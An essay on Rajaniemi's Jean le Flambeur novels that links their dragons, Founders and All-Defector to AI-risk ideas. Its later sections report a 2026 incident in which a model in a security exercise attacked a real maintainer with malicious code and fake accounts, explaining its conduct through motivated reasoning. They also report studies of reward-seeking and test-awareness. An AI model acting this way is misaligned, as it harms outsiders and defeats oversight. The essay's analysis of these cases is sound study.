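The trains to Sirr are a good test of whether wildcode plans. A planner that wanted to stop them would look for any action that worked, so it could bury the track in sand or bring down a bridge instead of infecting an engine. Wildcode apparently does nothing of the sort, although the railway runs straight through it. The masrurs, jinn guerrillas who object to a plan to let Sobornost machines into the desert, do attack trains. As uploaded people, they can work out that the trains matter to their enemies.

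Replicators can become harder to stop without any planning. If they make copying errors, some will help, and the copies that have them will spread. After enough generations, the result may look as clever as something an engineer designed. But evolution can keep only what has already worked, so replicators have to meet an obstacle many times before they get past it. An optimizer can plan for the obstacle in advance and may need only one attempt. Sirr could probably rely on its Seals as long as wildcode changed slowly, but a dragon's keepers couldn't assume that a vir that had held it so far would continue to do so.

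A planner may also choose replication as a means. The paperclip maximizer does this when it sends out self-copying probes, and the All-Defector wants to do it with the universe. Branwen explains that other universes might already be rewriting their own laws to expand as fast as possible, and one of them could erase ours before anyone here noticed. The All-Defector therefore intends to use the Jewel to do the same thing first. Reimer, reviewing the third novel, calls the result "viral spacetime". It would spread as blindly as wildcode, but it would exist only because a mind had compared the alternatives and decided that this one would win.

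## Whether minds copied from people are safer than dragons

People caused most of the catastrophes in the Jean le Flambeur novels, and only the Spike has no known culprit. According to TV Tropes, Jean learns in *The Causal Angel* that he and Joséphine Pellegrini were responsible for the Collapse. Zoku agents destroyed Mars, and Matjek Chen made the dragons that ate the Earth.

This suggests another reading of the trilogy, in which the worst dangers come from human desires and the dragons are one way of acting on them. No critic seems to have stated this reading outright, so the case for it rests on the plot. *Review Of The Quantum Thief Trilogy* comes closest, because Branwen thinks the main characters are defined by what they want.

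After its failure with the dragons, the Sobornost went back to building everything from human minds. As TV Tropes points out, every Sobornost system therefore runs on a spliced and mutilated copy of somebody. The Sobornost says it values every individual, but it counts only the original as an individual, so its owners can do what they like with the copies. Locking up a dragon presumably hurts nobody, since dragons aren't conscious, but gogols are people, and the Sobornost's safer technology harms them even when it works perfectly.

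Editing also weakens the reason for trusting human minds. In the chapter of *The Quantum Thief* that Reactor published, Jean's first opponent is a warmind with hundreds of human eyes on stalks. He tries to make small talk, but doesn't know if it can hear him. If its makers changed the mind as much as the body, little of the human mind may be left to restrain it.

### Wanting the same thing for ever

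Anyone who captures a copy of a Founder can edit it, so the other copies need a way to tell which copies to trust. Branwen argues that the Founders rely on desire. A copy that still wants what the original wanted will act as the original would have, so the others can treat it as the same person. A password wouldn't work, because whoever copies the mind gets the password too.

Each Founder's secret code is a memory of whatever fixed that desire. Pellegrini's is her dying wish, as she uploaded, that her lover Jean would come back to her some day. Sumanguru's is full of blood, fire and screaming children, and he wants enemies to destroy. Chen remembers livestreaming his father's assassination, and has been determined ever since to defeat death.

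The drawback is that a Founder can never change. Most people get over a lost lover eventually, but a copy of Pellegrini who did so would no longer count as Pellegrini. Bostrom expected software that can copy itself to protect its goal more carefully than it protects any one body, and the Founders do this although they began as human beings. One reason to think a human mind is safer than an optimizer is that people can be talked out of things, but the Founders have given up that capacity to change.

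Copies can fight each other even when they want the same things. TV Tropes mentions that some Founders are at war with themselves, and that the Founders programmed every uploaded mind, including their own later copies, to feel religious awe towards them. They would hardly need to do this if wanting the same things were enough to prevent conflict. Shared wants may even cause conflict, since two copies of Pellegrini who both want Jean have a reason to fight over him.

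### Chen's reasons

Chen's wish to abolish death sounds humane, and he seems to have had it before his father was killed. In the opening of *The Causal Angel* that Rajaniemi published, the copy of Chen at age four finishes C. S. Lewis's *The Last Battle*, in which Narnia ends and its heroes turn out to be dead. "They can't just all die! It's not fair!" he tells Jean, and asks for a different ending. His father's assassination may later have left Chen unable to weigh anything else against his hatred of death.

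That would help explain how somebody who hates death could destroy a planet. The Sobornost's Great Common Task draws on Fedorov's hope of raising the dead. If Chen expected the Kaminari Jewel to end death and undo past deaths, he could regard the people he killed as only temporarily lost. In the optimizer's formula, his U would give nearly all its weight to one outcome, and he would accept almost any loss to make it slightly more likely.

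This account of his reasoning is an inference, but the release looks deliberate. Branwen describes a dragon "deployed to destroy Earth", and Chen's dragons had orders not to touch the vir that held his childhood self. Dragons that escaped from an experiment by accident would be unlikely to have such orders.

Human desires also save people in these books. Jean could erase the boy's last few days and return him to the imaginary beach where he had been playing alone, but decides that "there are lines that have to be drawn". He later sacrifices himself to save the boy. Just before Mars is destroyed, Isidore unlocks everyone's private memories so that people can comfort each other. A dragon would do none of this, so the plot supports only the narrower claim that copied people are dangerous when they have enormous power and can't change their minds.

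### The All-Defector

The All-Defector, the Dilemma Prison inmate that always betrays, is a harder case because it doesn't seem to have recognisably human wants. TV Tropes describes it as a perfect sociopath that believes in nothing but its own survival, and says its exact nature is never really clear.

Always betraying is usually a poor strategy. In Robert Axelrod's first tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, a player earned 5 points for betraying a cooperator, 3 when both cooperated, 1 when both betrayed, and 0 for cooperating with a betrayer. Over 200 rounds, two players who always cooperate earn 600 points each. A constant betrayer playing against "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other 199, for a total of 204.

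To do better, a betrayer needs opponents who go on cooperating. The All-Defector gets them by simulating people well enough to predict what they will do. It always defects, so it doesn't need the predictions to choose its own move and must use them to get the other player to cooperate. Appearing as its opponent's double probably helps it do this. Someone who faces an exact copy of himself may reason that both will make the same choice, so they will get either 3 points each or 1 point each. He lowers his gun because 3 is better, and the All-Defector shoots him.

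The jailers were trying to breed cooperators and assumed that the winners would be cooperators, but their system simply copied whoever won. AI researchers worry about the same mistake in training, where a system learns to earn its reward in a way its designers didn't intend.

What happens next also follows the theory. Pellegrini lets the All-Defector out because she thinks she can use it, and it enslaves her. It gains control of Sobornost warships and the vast computing power in Chen's guberniya, then goes after the Jewel to carry out its plan to overwrite every other universe. According to TV Tropes, the All-Defector thinks any rational being would do the same, and takes its own survival as proof that nobody has managed it yet.

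This makes the All-Defector a better portrait of a misaligned AI than the dragons are. Everybody knows that dragons are dangerous, so nobody trusts one. The AI in Bostrom's and Omohundro's arguments is more worrying because it understands people and has reason to behave well until they can no longer stop it. The All-Defector also understands people, and uses what it knows against them. The main difference is that the AI in those arguments seeks survival as a means to some other goal, such as making paperclips, while survival is the All-Defector's only goal.

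It loses because it simulates Jean too well. To predict someone that exactly, it has to run a working copy of him, and Jean's greatest skill is escaping from prisons. With a guberniya's resources, it makes so many accurate copies of him that some break out into the vir where it is running them.

### The Jewel's test

Everyone who wants the Kaminari Jewel has to pass its test. Branwen explains that the test can't be fooled because it traces causality, and that it rejects anyone whose ideals are unworthy. The result depends on what actually produced the wish, so a liar can't pass by behaving well while someone is watching, as they could with an ordinary test.

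The Founders can't pass the Jewel's test, and can't improve themselves without ceasing to be who they are, so they look for somebody else to make the wish. Chen wants his childhood self, who is still innocent, to make it. Pellegrini hopes that Mieli will, a warrior she made and gave free will. An earlier and more ruthless Jean had his memory wiped and arranged his own imprisonment, hoping that the Dilemma Prison would turn him into somebody kind enough to use the Jewel.

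Chen's plan might have worked without any deception. The boy already thinks death is unfair, so he could sincerely wish for its end without knowing what his adult self had done to get him there. A test of the wisher's character can therefore miss some of what is wrong with a plan.

Branwen recommends that readers know something about "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", a 2004 proposal by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. It concerns what a superintelligent AI should do for humanity, given that people often ask for the wrong thing. In one of his examples, a man wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. A machine that gave him box A would be obeying him without giving him what he wanted.

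Yudkowsky extended this to everyone. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would act where those improved wishes agreed. The Jewel does much less, since it can turn away a bad wisher but can't make the wish wiser. Yudkowsky also wanted to leave room for moral progress, so that an AI wouldn't bind people for ever to what they wanted when it was switched on, the way the Founders have bound themselves.

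The two schemes also differ in whose wishes count. Mieli passes the test and saves the zoku of Supra City. According to TV Tropes, this leaves the surviving Founders without serious opposition and free to do as they like with everyone left behind. The gogols would have had a say under Yudkowsky's proposal, at least if copied people count as people.

Rajaniemi's early story "Deus Ex Homine" (2005) had already dealt with wishes that are granted without any test. In it, a plague gives people a self-improving AI that turns them into gods by carrying out their will. The story illustrates the danger of human wants more clearly than any dragon does, because the AI has no rival goal of its own and the trouble comes from what people do when nothing can refuse them.

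### Accident or misuse

AI-risk researchers often distinguish accidents, in which a system does something nobody wanted, from misuse, in which somebody intends the harm. The dragons are a case of both, since the Sobornost made them by accident and Chen then used them deliberately. Better people might never have released them, but Chen could destroy the Earth this way only because the failed experiment had left him with the weapon.

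Rajaniemi now works on a similar problem at Red Queen Bio. When OpenAI invested in the company, he described the danger mainly as misuse. The Star's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025) reports that he said defences should advance at least as fast as the people trying to use AI models to harm others. In a public exchange soon after, he said he was also very concerned about AI systems gaining direct control of automated laboratories and DNA synthesis.

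In the description of his May 2026 interview on the Core Memory podcast, *The Startup Trying to Save Us From AI Bioweapons*, the company's task is to outthink "bad actors and/or AI systems run amok". That wording is the podcast's, not Rajaniemi's, so it is weak evidence of how he would divide the risk between the two dangers.

His company can do useful work without settling the question, because an antibody that binds to a virus will do so whether a terrorist or a machine designed the virus. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI-backed Red Queen Bio designs antibodies with AI* that the company has raised $36 million and plans its first clinical trials in 2027, starting with antibodies against bird flu and other influenza viruses. AI designs the antibodies, the laboratory tests them, and the models use the results to improve the next designs. The novels have no comparable defence against dragons,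 only the factions' ban.

### Do human origins bring human values?

The Sobornost assumes that a mind copied from a person will be easier to live with than one built from scratch. No one can test this on uploaded minds yet. Today's AI models are a partial substitute because they learn from human writing, whereas the dragons don't follow the human design at all. But a model trained on text isn't a copied brain, and it may have learned what people say about right and wrong without acquiring whatever makes them act on it.

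An incident in July 2026 shows how much the two can differ. In a security exercise, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model had internet access and that the usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations.

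In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The model had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested whether this was an honest mistake. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. They took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Then they either let the model continue, using a simulator to supply the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

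After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Its arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often bad. For example, it concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because they had a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported carrying on. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", psychologists' term for people arguing themselves into what they already want to believe.

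Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Attempts to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
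| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The models' reasons for holding back matter as much as the rates. When Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 stopped, they mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver any code in these challenges, but mostly because it saw practical obstacles. It often attacked when the researchers replayed the July incident. The newer Claude models also suspected more often that somebody was testing their alignment, so the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement is real. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

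The study bears on the novels' premise because it is evidence that a system can know what people would consider harmful and do it anyway. That makes Mythos 5 more like a Founder than a dragon, since a dragon would have no need to excuse itself. The study can't show whether a copied brain would behave the same way. It also can't show where the behaviour came from, because the researchers had little information about how Anthropic trained the model.

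Training after the human text is one possible source. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the attempts that succeed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one such run and taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. So a model that starts from human writing can move towards whatever earns reward as training goes on. This is a problem for the Sobornost's assumption, because a mind's origin may matter less than what somebody has selected it for since. But the run included no safety training, so it can't show how well such training would have prevented the change.

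Training on many kinds of task could encourage a model to seek reward, because that habit can help in all of them. If 1,000 training attempts were spread evenly over ten kinds of task, a trick that helps with one kind could earn reward in only 100 attempts, while working out what the grader rewards could help in all 1,000.

The Dilemma Prison would favour the All-Defector for the same reason. Simulating whoever is in the next cell works on nearly everyone, while a trick that fools only warminds is useless against a thief. But such selection doesn't determine how any particular mind will change. The prison that produced the All-Defector also made Jean kinder, as his earlier self had hoped. He was then so horrified by the rest of his old plan that he refused to carry it out.
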